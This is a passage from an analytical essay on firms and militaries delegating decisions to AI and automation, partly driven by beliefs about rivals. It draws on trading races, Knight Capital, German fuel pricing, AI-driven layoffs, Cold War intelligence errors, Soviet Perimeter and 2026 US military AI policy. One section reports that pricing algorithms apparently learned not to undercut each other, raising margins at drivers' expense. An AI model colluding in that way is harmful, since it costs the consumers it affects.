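| **Copied Birch** | 65% likely to be a good judge | 46% |
| **Kept the reviewers** | 13% | 53% |

One favourable and one unfavourable assessment leave the probability at 50%. Alder's chief executive then gets an average rating of about 56% if she copies and 33% if she keeps the reviewers. Holding back becomes better for her reputation only once she is about 88% sure that the system is unreliable. An insurer losing money on bad claims would want her to stop when she was much less sure than that.

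She might copy Birch even though she thinks the system will probably fail, whereas in an informational cascade people copy because they think the evidence favours it. Being wrong alongside Birch would do her reputation little harm, because good judges can share a mistake, but holding back alone from a system that works would make her look like a guesser. In terms of the earlier model, her personal *d* is much larger than her personal *m*, even if the firm's *d* is not much larger than its *m*.

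In *Management Fashion* (1996), the organisational theorist Eric Abrahamson argued that managers feel pressure to copy because they need to appear both rational and up to date. In his account, consultants, business schools and the business press compete to define which techniques count as modern, and managers adopt what these fashion setters promote. Even honest fashion setters have more to gain from announcing a new technique than from reporting that an old one still works.

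*What Bandwagons Bring* (2000), by Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein, found evidence that executives benefit from following management fashions. Among 100 of the largest American industrial companies, those associated with popular techniques of the time, such as quality programmes and teams, didn't perform better financially, but people admired them more and their chief executives earned more. The study measured how closely the press linked a company to a technique, so the results may partly reflect good publicity rather than what managers did.

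Boards and journalists can see a company's AI announcements, but they rarely see who makes individual decisions. An executive who mainly wants to look modern could announce an AI claims system and quietly leave the decisions to her human reviewers. Concern for reputation therefore better explains why companies adopt AI or exaggerate their use of it than why they delegate decisions to it, unless investors ask for lower staff costs as proof.

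### Racing to trade faster

Trading firms raced to automate long before the current wave of AI. When the price of a share index changes in Chicago, traders in New York can profit from related prices that haven't caught up. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied one such pair of prices. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. People can't take part in decisions that fast, so a firm that wanted these profits had to let software trade.

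Trading firms knew, rather than suspected, that their rivals were automating, because a slower firm's order arrived after the opportunity was gone. But they couldn't tell how much faster their rivals would be the next year. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds.

The profit on each opportunity stayed about the same as the race sped up. Budish and colleagues therefore describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, so accurate information about rivals wouldn't have stopped it.

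Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the cost in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2022). They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders, which showed who had lost each race. They found that races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume and estimated that races cost investors around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. This loss came from rivalry rather than false belief. It is also poor evidence about unreliable software, since the algorithms mostly did what their owners intended.

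Knight Capital, an American trading firm, wanted to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The programme opened on 1 August 2012, less than a month after the SEC approved it. Knight added new code to its order-routing system in the last days of July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and that function was still on the server the technician missed.

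When trading began, the server kept sending out orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the problem to them. Knight lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

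Knight knew the launch date and could expect competitors to be ready for it, so a belief about rivals may have added to the pressure. But in its 2013 order against the firm, the SEC blamed weak controls. Knight had left the unused function in place for years, had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation, and didn't act on 97 automated warning emails sent before the market opened. A later launch would have given staff more time to find the error, but there still would have been no rule requiring them to look for it. Knight had also delegated trading to software years earlier, so the case is better evidence about how much a mistake can cost when nobody can stop a system quickly than about the decision to delegate.

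### Guessing who sets the price of petrol

German petrol stations are a rare case where competitors can see a rival's decision immediately without knowing whether a person or software made it. Stations must report every price change to the competition authority, which passes the data to consumer apps. Pricing software became widely available in Germany around 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it.

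Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020. They looked for stations that suddenly changed how often they adjusted prices, how large the adjustments were, and how quickly they reacted to a nearby competitor. A station that made several of these changes at about the same time probably had new software. The method could mislabel some stations, since a new manager might also start changing prices more often.

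The 2020 version found that where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. Margins didn't rise until about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other.

Early delegation was therefore hardly a mistake for the stations, though drivers paid for it. A station that suspected its neighbour of using an algorithm had a reason to buy one, but a joint agreement would have led them to automate earlier, not to wait. The researchers needed a large database and statistical tests to identify likely adopters, so a station owner watching the price board across the road would have had little more than a suspicion.

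### Replacing service staff and hiring them back

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of these with an AI voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls increased instead. Managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*.

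The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal over the call figures. In August, the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the 45 jobs redundant, and it let staff choose whether to stay (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The reversal brought overtime and embarrassment, but the bank still had most of the people it needed. It could have discovered its error by counting calls for longer. The job cuts look premature, but a wrong workload forecast would explain them without any fear of rival banks.

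Klarna's retreat has a similar explanation, since its chief executive blamed an excessive focus on cutting costs. Competition may have contributed to that focus, but Klarna also had a reason to look efficient to investors because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive isn't evidence that Klarna believed its competitors had already replaced their staff.

Ford's case involved engineers rather than service staff, and many accounts simplify it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford let its veteran engineers go and put 350 of them back on quality checks in June 2026. But according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers over three years, and only some were former employees. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that AI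 and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

Poon's explanation is about what the technology could do, not what other carmakers were doing. Ford's chief executive put the savings from lower warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars, which gives a rough idea of what poor quality had been costing. The AI didn't cause all of that cost, because cars have faults for many reasons. Ford kept its AI tools, and a spokesperson told Bussewitz that they had been an important part of the improvement.

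Nobody knows how common these reversals are. SmarterArticles cites an SHL survey in which 19.1% of employed Americans said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. That would be about 30 million of the roughly 160 million Americans in work, which is very hard to believe when only 14% of McKinsey's respondents at AI-using organisations reported any overall decline in staff. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives a more plausible figure. In some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision.

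If that is right, about two thirds had done neither. Some of them may be hiding their regrets, and others may have been right to automate. Rehiring doesn't prove the first decision was a mistake, since a firm that can recruit easily may find it cheaper to learn by trying. The public explanations for these cases mostly concern costs and overconfidence in the technology, not beliefs about competitors.

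### Are large firms too slow?

Some advisers think delay is the bigger problem. In a *Fortune* commentary, *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ryan McManus argues that companies outside the leading AI laboratories need to speed up. McManus heads the New York chapter of an association of company directors and runs a firm that advises boards on AI. He attributes the delay to a shortage of skilled people, caution and executives protecting themselves, and warns those executives that they have competitors who "won't wait".

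McManus's figures mostly show that boards are unprepared. Only 22% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed that their boards oversee AI, and 29% of leaders thought their boards had the right expertise to advise on using it. An unprepared board might wait too long, but it might also approve a system it doesn't understand. McManus himself cites Ford as a company that moved too fast.

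Tinkoff and colleagues provide better evidence of missed opportunities. In their 2026 survey, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any increase in their organisation's operating profit to it. That share hadn't changed in a year. These results may mean that firms are slow to reorganise around a useful technology, as American steelmakers were with the basic oxygen furnace. They may also mean that people overestimate how much time they save, or that they save it on tasks that don't affect profit.

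Tinkoff and colleagues also compared the 6% of respondents who reported the largest financial benefits with everyone else. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. The group had only 92 members, and successful companies may have more money to spend on both redesign and checking. But the pattern fits a company that adopts AI quickly and is careful about what it delegates. Such a company is hard to place on a single scale from too slow to too fast.

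## What happened when earlier military races rested on wrong beliefs?

Companies seldom reveal what they believed about a competitor when they decided to automate. Governments record such beliefs in intelligence estimates and release some of them decades later, so historians can compare a government's fears with what its rival actually had. Most of this evidence concerns building weapons rather than delegating decisions, but the Soviet Union also automated part of its nuclear command while it feared an American attack.

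### The German atomic bomb

For most of the Second World War, the scientists and officials of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, believed they were racing Germany, and many thought Germany was ahead.

The Allies had good reasons at first to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Germany started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports the following April, months before President Roosevelt read Albert Einstein's letter about the danger. Germany later captured a Norwegian plant that was the world's largest producer of heavy water, a material useful in reactors. German scientists also knew roughly how much material a bomb would need. Physics World describes a wartime German report that put the amount at 10 to 100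 kg, close to the Allied estimate of 2 to 100 kg.

Later evidence was much thinner. The Allies knew that Germany had uranium and wanted heavy water, but had little else except rumours. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped to Britain in 1943, he brought a drawing of a German reactor, but nobody at Los Alamos was sure how to interpret it. The United States pressed on with its atomic bomb project. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) puts the project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP by 1944.

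Germany had barely entered the race for an atomic bomb. By mid-1941 its researchers doubted that a bomb was feasible, partly because a miscalculation had led them to rule out graphite as a cheap alternative to heavy water. American scientists had stopped publishing their results, so the Germans couldn't learn of the mistake from journals. The historian Wellerstein writes in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* (2016) that Germany chose to pursue reactors instead of bombs and lacked the fear of a rival project that drove the Allies. When Germany surrendered, its scientists still hadn't achieved the chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team had produced in Chicago in December 1942.

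The Allies learned this from a team called Alsos, which followed the advancing armies across Europe and searched for evidence. In November 1944 it found papers at the University of Strasbourg showing that the German work had not got beyond research. Alsos's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies' last doubts ended in April 1945, when they captured most of the German uranium.

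The first American test was still eight months away when Alsos reached Strasbourg, yet the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave once it became clear that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to *Rotblat Account*, others with similar doubts most often stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Security officials forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure gave his colleagues little cause to reconsider staying.

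Fear of Germany had never been the only motive. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This is one man's memory, published forty years later, but it fits Wellerstein's view that the aim gradually shifted from deterring Germany to using the bomb first, against Japan.

Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him to show how uncertainty about a rival can make people favour speed over safety. They also mention the physicist Edward Teller's worry that a test might set fire to the atmosphere. Their argument applies to the early years but not to the test itself, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, when the United States had other reasons to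 hurry. The early fear still mattered because the schedule was tight. Wellerstein reckons that a delay of a few months would have left no bombs ready to use before the war ended.

### Bombers and missiles that weren't there

In the 1950s, American officials twice believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in weapons that could reach the United States. The first scare, the "bomber gap", grew after a 1955 air display in Moscow, where the same heavy bombers apparently flew past more than once and foreign observers counted them again. American officials soon estimated that the Soviet Union would build several hundred of these bombers by about 1960, and the United States sped up its own production. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and their photographs showed too few bombers at Soviet bases to support the forecasts. The Soviet force turned out to number fewer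 than 200.

The "missile gap" followed almost at once. In October 1957 a Soviet rocket put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The launch was not evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written for a senior CIA official, lists different agencies' forecasts from a year earlier of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have ready on their launchers.

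| Forecast made in 1960 by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| **Army and Navy** | 50 | 200 |
| **CIA** | 150 | 400 |
| **Air Force** | 200 | 700 |

The Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Even the lowest US forecast was about twelve times too high, and the US Air Force's was fifty times too high. The official US estimate of September 1961 cut the number to between 10 and 25, which was still too high, according to Weapons and Warfare.

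Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the false belief in a Soviet missile lead for the American build-up, from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. The dates support this only in part. The belief may explain why the United States ordered so many missiles so early, but nearly all of the growth came after the estimate of Soviet missiles had fallen. As with the atomic bomb, correcting the belief didn't stop the programme. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and his government might have found it awkward to cut the programme after learning that the gap favoured the United States.

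The forecasts were also more accurate than they seemed in 1961. An American estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, so the Army and Navy's figure of 200 was roughly right but a year early. Launcher counts can't show whether the Soviet Union was responding to the American build-up, as the spiral model would predict, or carrying out plans it had held all along.

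### Soviet germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Soviet officials nevertheless believed the Americans had secretly kept a programme.

Some of the Soviet officials' evidence came from American agencies, which fed Moscow false reports, partly through a double agent, implying that secret biological weapons work was going on. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their account, in which the deception may have strengthened a belief that Soviet officials already held. Those officials could also see the United States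 closing its factories, but a government that planned to cheat on a ban would expect its rival's closures to be staged.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme. In their history of the programme, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that Soviet officials' false belief that the Americans were making an anthrax weapon "may have led" to a massive expansion of the Soviet Union's own anthrax work. But the programme lasted 65 years and began decades before the treaty, so the belief may explain why the Soviet Union made more germ weapons, but not why it had them in the first place.

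In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues put the deaths at more than 100 and wrongly date the accident to April 1982.) Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992 and ordered an end to the offensive biological weapons programme. Twenty years later, Leitenberg and Zilinskas still described the situation in the former Soviet Union as "ambiguous and unsatisfactory".

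### Machines to guard against a surprise attack

By 1981 Soviet leaders feared that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB, the Soviet security service, thought the balance of power was turning against the Soviet Union, and a new American administration was taking a tougher line. The KGB and military intelligence began RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of an attack.

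NATO exercises in Europe in autumn 1983 gave the Soviets more to worry about. They included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers and a rehearsal of new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Although NATO was only practising, participants sometimes slipped and referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes", according to the National Security Archive. Some observers later dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, but a study by the CIA (1997) concluded that genuine fear was closer to the truth.

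The RYAN effort included a computer model, best described publicly in a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board (PFIAB). The model compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that it might need to attack first. It used more than 40,000 weighted items, and over 200 KGB employees entered new data, according to extracts in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

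People chose the inputs and the model combined them into an assessment. Nothing suggests that it could give orders. The American report nevertheless describes the Soviets as "highly dependent" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leaders kept formal authority, but the model may have gained some real authority over how frightened they were. Nobody has shown that its score changed a particular decision.

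Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", came closer to delegation. Soviet engineers designed it in the 1970s so that a sudden strike on the leadership couldn't paralyse the whole arsenal. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) made it widely known in the West and described a test on 13 November 1984, when the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart.

Accounts differ on how much of the Dead Hand system was automatic. Blair wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. In later descriptions, which draw on people who worked on the system, the last step was left to a person. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, the system first looked for signs of a nuclear attack, then checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could, and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack,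 it shut down. If it could not, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

The two versions may describe different stages, with the duty officers deciding whether to fire and rockets carrying radio transmitters then sending launch orders directly to missiles across the country. The system's existence and the 1984 test are well established, but the evidence that the officers were free to refuse comes largely from former insiders. Officers in a sealed bunker would also have had almost no way to check the machine's reports, so their control would have been weak if judged by whether a person can inspect the evidence before approving.

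Perimeter's developers claimed that it made a hasty war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their explanation that a leader who was sure of retaliation would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the logic is sound, because delegating the decision to retaliate made it less risky to wait before deciding whether to launch. Because the system was secret, though, it could only calm Soviet leaders and couldn't deter Americans who had never heard of it.

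Perimeter is also an imperfect precedent for suspicion between Alder and Birch. Soviet leaders automated part of their command because they feared an American strike, not because they thought the United States had automated its own. The fear of imminent attack faded in the second half of the 1980s, but the system remained. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation commented on reports that Perimeter was still operating.

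### Why the errors lasted

Planners often prepared for the worst case and then began to treat it as the likely one. Preparing for the worst case can be sensible. If a German atomic bomb would have meant Allied defeat, even a one-in-ten chance of one justified a large Allied project, so planners did not need a precise estimate. But people can later mistake a planning figure for a finding.

Analysts also filled gaps in what they knew about a rival's bomb project with their opinion of that country's science as a whole, according to *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence (Houghton, 2013). Americans held German science in awe, so they overrated the German project. They based their estimates of the Soviet project on speculation and on American and German experience. They expected no Soviet bomb before 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

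Rivals' boasts made matters worse. The State Department's September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* noted that Soviet propaganda had carefully cultivated an image of great missile strength. Khrushchev later admitted that he had been bluffing. He presumably wanted to discourage the Americans, but he gave them a reason to build more missiles. Firms that exaggerate their automation to impress investors similarly risk giving competitors a reason to automate.

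Some agencies stood to gain from alarm about Soviet missiles. The Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles, and in November 1959 its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, predicted that the Soviets would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963. Weapons and Warfare calls him the worst offender among officers who used the scare to seek bigger budgets. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced the lowest forecasts. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, since people can sincerely prefer assumptions that suit their employer. A paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* says the official estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, though the CIA also had an interest in that conclusion.

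The hardest problem was proving an absence. When U-2 flights found hardly any missiles, General Curtis LeMay argued that they must be in the areas the planes hadn't photographed, according to Military Wiki. This was a convenient argument, but not a foolish one. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a large hidden force exists or doesn't, and that the flights so far would have found such a force 40% of the time. After they find nothing, the probability that it exists should fall only to

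(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38.

If the search would have found it 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. Spy satellites made that kind of search possible, because they could photograph far more of the country than aircraft could. According to Gresham, the CORONA satellites and other new sources made the estimates credible enough to guide policy.

Testimony was much less effective. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supplied evidence that the Soviet missile force was small. The evidence had little immediate effect because it contradicted what analysts expected, and they weren't yet sure they could trust him. President Eisenhower had known from U-2 photographs that Khrushchev was lying, but he kept the photographs secret to protect the flights, and his critics didn't believe his reassurances.

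Something similar may have happened during the war. A 1994 article published by the Federation of American Scientists claims that British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get a bomb, and that the Americans didn't accept this. The article may be unreliable, because it also claims that German scientists deliberately played down the possibility of a bomb, which most historians reject. But Wellerstein also doubts that many of the Allies would have believed Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, if he had plainly told Bohr in 1941 that Germany wasn't building a bomb.

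The mistaken beliefs about bombs, bombers and missiles ended when one side could see for itself what the other had. The Alsos mission could search laboratories, and satellites could photograph launch sites. Neither method would have done much to correct the belief that America had secret germ weapons, because a small laboratory can look like any other building.

### When suspicion was right

Writers on arms races return to these cases because the fears turned out to be false or exaggerated, so the cases are no guide to how often such fears are false. Estimating that would require a list of every time a government suspected a rival, including the times it was right, and the times it should have been suspicious but wasn't.

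The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb nearly four years earlier than American intelligence had forecast. Houghton describes how the American government had rebuilt its atomic intelligence without urgency because it thought it had plenty of time. The government also underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik. These two surprises probably made the missile gap more believable, since they gave officials reason to distrust a reassuring estimate.

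Britain misplaced its trust in 1935, when it signed a naval agreement limiting Germany's fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström describe how British leaders found Hitler's true strength hard to assess and thought trusting him was a chance worth taking, but he was signing treaties he didn't intend to respect. Suspicion would also have been a poor general rule. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963.

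Secret programmes that nobody reacted to are also easy to overlook. South Africa had six nuclear weapons by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that its secrecy helped prevent a race, because rivals didn't know how far behind they were. The mistake of underestimating South Africa may have kept other countries from arming.

Larger studies avoid picking famous cases, but most don't examine mistaken beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues review research on whether arms races lead to war, which has found a link for some kinds of race but not others. Such research can't show how often the states involved had misjudged each other.

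A fear can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. Glaser asks whether arming was a state's best available policy, and a state can only choose on the evidence it has. By that standard, the Allied decision to pursue a bomb in 1942 looks sound, even though Germany was about to drop out of the race. After Strasbourg, the project needed a justification other than fear of Germany. The missile build-up is harder to defend as a response to Soviet strength once the president had the September 1961 estimate, although planners who expected the Soviet force to grow were right.

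Errors in either direction are harmful because different rivals call for different policies. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) explains that the standard response to a greedy state is to deter it, but the same firmness can make an insecure state more dangerous. The Soviet Union of the 1970s is hard to classify this way because it was both frightened and deceitful. Moscow distrusted the United States even though it had given up its germ weapons, while Western governments trusted Soviet compliance too much and didn't learn the full scale of the cheating until scientists began to defect in 1989. The treaty both sides had signed didn't provide for routine inspections, which might have corrected either mistake.

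## Are militaries delegating to AI because of what they think rivals are doing?

Armed forces have a reason to delegate decisions to AI that insurers lack. Alder may lose a customer if it pays a claim two days late, but a ship's crew that takes two minutes to approve a shot at an incoming missile may be killed before it can fire. Some defence officials fear that a force that keeps people in its chain of decisions will lose to one that does not. If they are right, a commander who suspects that the other side has removed people from its chain of decisions has a strong reason to do the same.

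### The argument from speed

Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to decide faster, even if they decide badly. Chinese military writers have described a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, introduced many English-speaking readers to the idea in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017).

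Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) how such a process could reinforce itself. Autonomy lets attackers use swarms of drones that overwhelm human defenders, so the defenders automate too. As machines take over more tasks, people can no longer supervise them properly and have to trust them.

Suppose 600 drones reach an air base within 90 seconds, and an officer needs 15 seconds to check one target and approve a shot. Each officer can handle six drones, so the base would need 100 officers on duty. The commander has to decide in advance whether to prepare for such an attack. In Ukraine, a strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. With crews of that size, an enemy would need at least 1,800 people to launch 600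 drones at once, so a swarm this big is likely only if the enemy has delegated much of the flying and targeting to AI. How much the commander should delegate therefore depends partly on how much he believes the enemy has delegated.

The same example shows that the argument from speed may justify only limited delegation. The commander could let software fire without approval only at small drones, only above the base and only during a raid. Planning next month's campaign takes days, so saving a few minutes is a poor reason to delegate it to a machine. The argument also requires that speed matter more than accuracy, and an instant reaction doesn't help if a defence system shoots down its own side's aircraft.

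Work asked what to do if competitors delegate. A government that thinks this way would leave decisions to humans as long as its rivals did. It is therefore in a stag hunt, and suspecting that a rival has delegated can change its choice. Other officials believe that the faster side wins whatever its rival does. They should want to delegate even against an enemy they know to be cautious, so suspicion gives them no additional reason.

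### An AI race with no named opponent

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted the second view in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to make this a primary criterion when buying them.

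By "alignment", Hegseth may have meant what people who work on AI safety mean, that a system pursues the goals its designers intend. He may also have meant agreement among the department's many offices, since the surrounding sentences are about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology. Either way, he accepts more risk in return for speed, and he doesn't make this depend on anything a rival does.

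Hegseth cites no rival's conduct as evidence. He refers to "adversaries", and once to "AI-enabled adversaries", but names no country, weapon or incident. He says the pace of innovation in America's own private sector is fuelling the race, and that the United States is ahead and must build on its lead. During the missile gap, by contrast, officials pointed to estimates of what the Soviet Union was building.

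A country in the lead may still hurry because it fears losing that lead, although laboratory evidence is mixed on whether being ahead makes people more careful. The memo's public text is better evidence of a wish to stay ahead than of a belief that a rival has already delegated decisions to AI. Its classified annex could contain intelligence about China or Russia, and may show that a specific fear lies behind the strategy.

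Most of what Hegseth ordered is the adoption of AI rather than the delegation of decisions to it. One of his seven priority projects gives three million military and civilian staff access to AI models, and another builds agents for office work. The project closest to delegation, called Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and "decision support", from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. It is unclear from the term "decision support" whether officers would still work through each problem or approve whatever the agents propose.

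The orders on testing matter more for whether delegation comes too early. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Some of these requirements may be unnecessary. But waiting had option value for Alder because it could learn from its tests, and a department that fields each new model within a month has little time to learn how that model fails.

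The memo also makes the department's own offices compete with each other, which gives programme managers good reason to move fast even if they never think about China. Officials are to rank AI projects by speed and impact every month, and to base future funding mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what it achieves. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

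### What American rules require

The main American rule on delegating the use of force is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to an analysis on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the directive only determines which systems need an extra review before development, although many people think it bans certain weapons. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined.

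Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the January memo apparently removed this requirement. The memo's public text doesn't mention the requirement. The organisation had grounds for concern because Hegseth told officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy, but that order is weaker evidence of removal than an explicit repeal would be.

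On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

The June memorandum is more careful than Hegseth's strategy. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate assessments of it by two former national security officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen describes a standard that requires AI to be reliable, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. Nguyen reads the memorandum as saying that the government needs both speed and safeguards, whereas Hegseth had ranked speed first. Horowitz, who worked on the directive's previous update, sees more continuity than change from the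 Biden administration's policy, because commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI. Horowitz also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out what it has written.

American officials don't always describe their own rules accurately. A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS in June that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires judgment about using such a weapon, but a commander might exercise that judgment hours before the weapon picks a target.

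A Chinese analyst who compared the statement with the directive could conclude that the Americans were lying, when the official may only have been careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international talks have not produced an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Two governments could therefore both promise to keep a human in the loop but mean very different things by it, as Alder and Birch do by "human approval".

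The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June that would define what human judgment requires. Liang explains that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how the system selects targets and of any failures or near misses. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang thought it uncertain whether the bill would become law.

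Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, came closer than Hegseth to citing rivals as a reason. He told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include "what the adversaries are doing", because American forces will need to respond to their new capabilities. But he was talking about capabilities in general and didn't claim that another country had stopped requiring human approval.

The offices that check AI systems are short of people and money. Government auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Liang reports that the year's budget request cut funding for the main weapons-testing office by two thirds. These gaps make early delegation more dangerous, but they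 are not signs that the Pentagon fears its rivals. The council that coordinates responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before Hegseth's memo, and officials told the auditors that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

### How Chinese writers see the United States

Kania found that Chinese military strategists followed American programmes closely and drew on them in their own thinking about AI. Gregory Allen, another American analyst, reported in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese officials worried about an AI arms race, but that most of the leadership thought growing military use of AI was inevitable and pursued it. If they expected every major power to adopt military AI regardless, evidence of American restraint might not have changed their minds.

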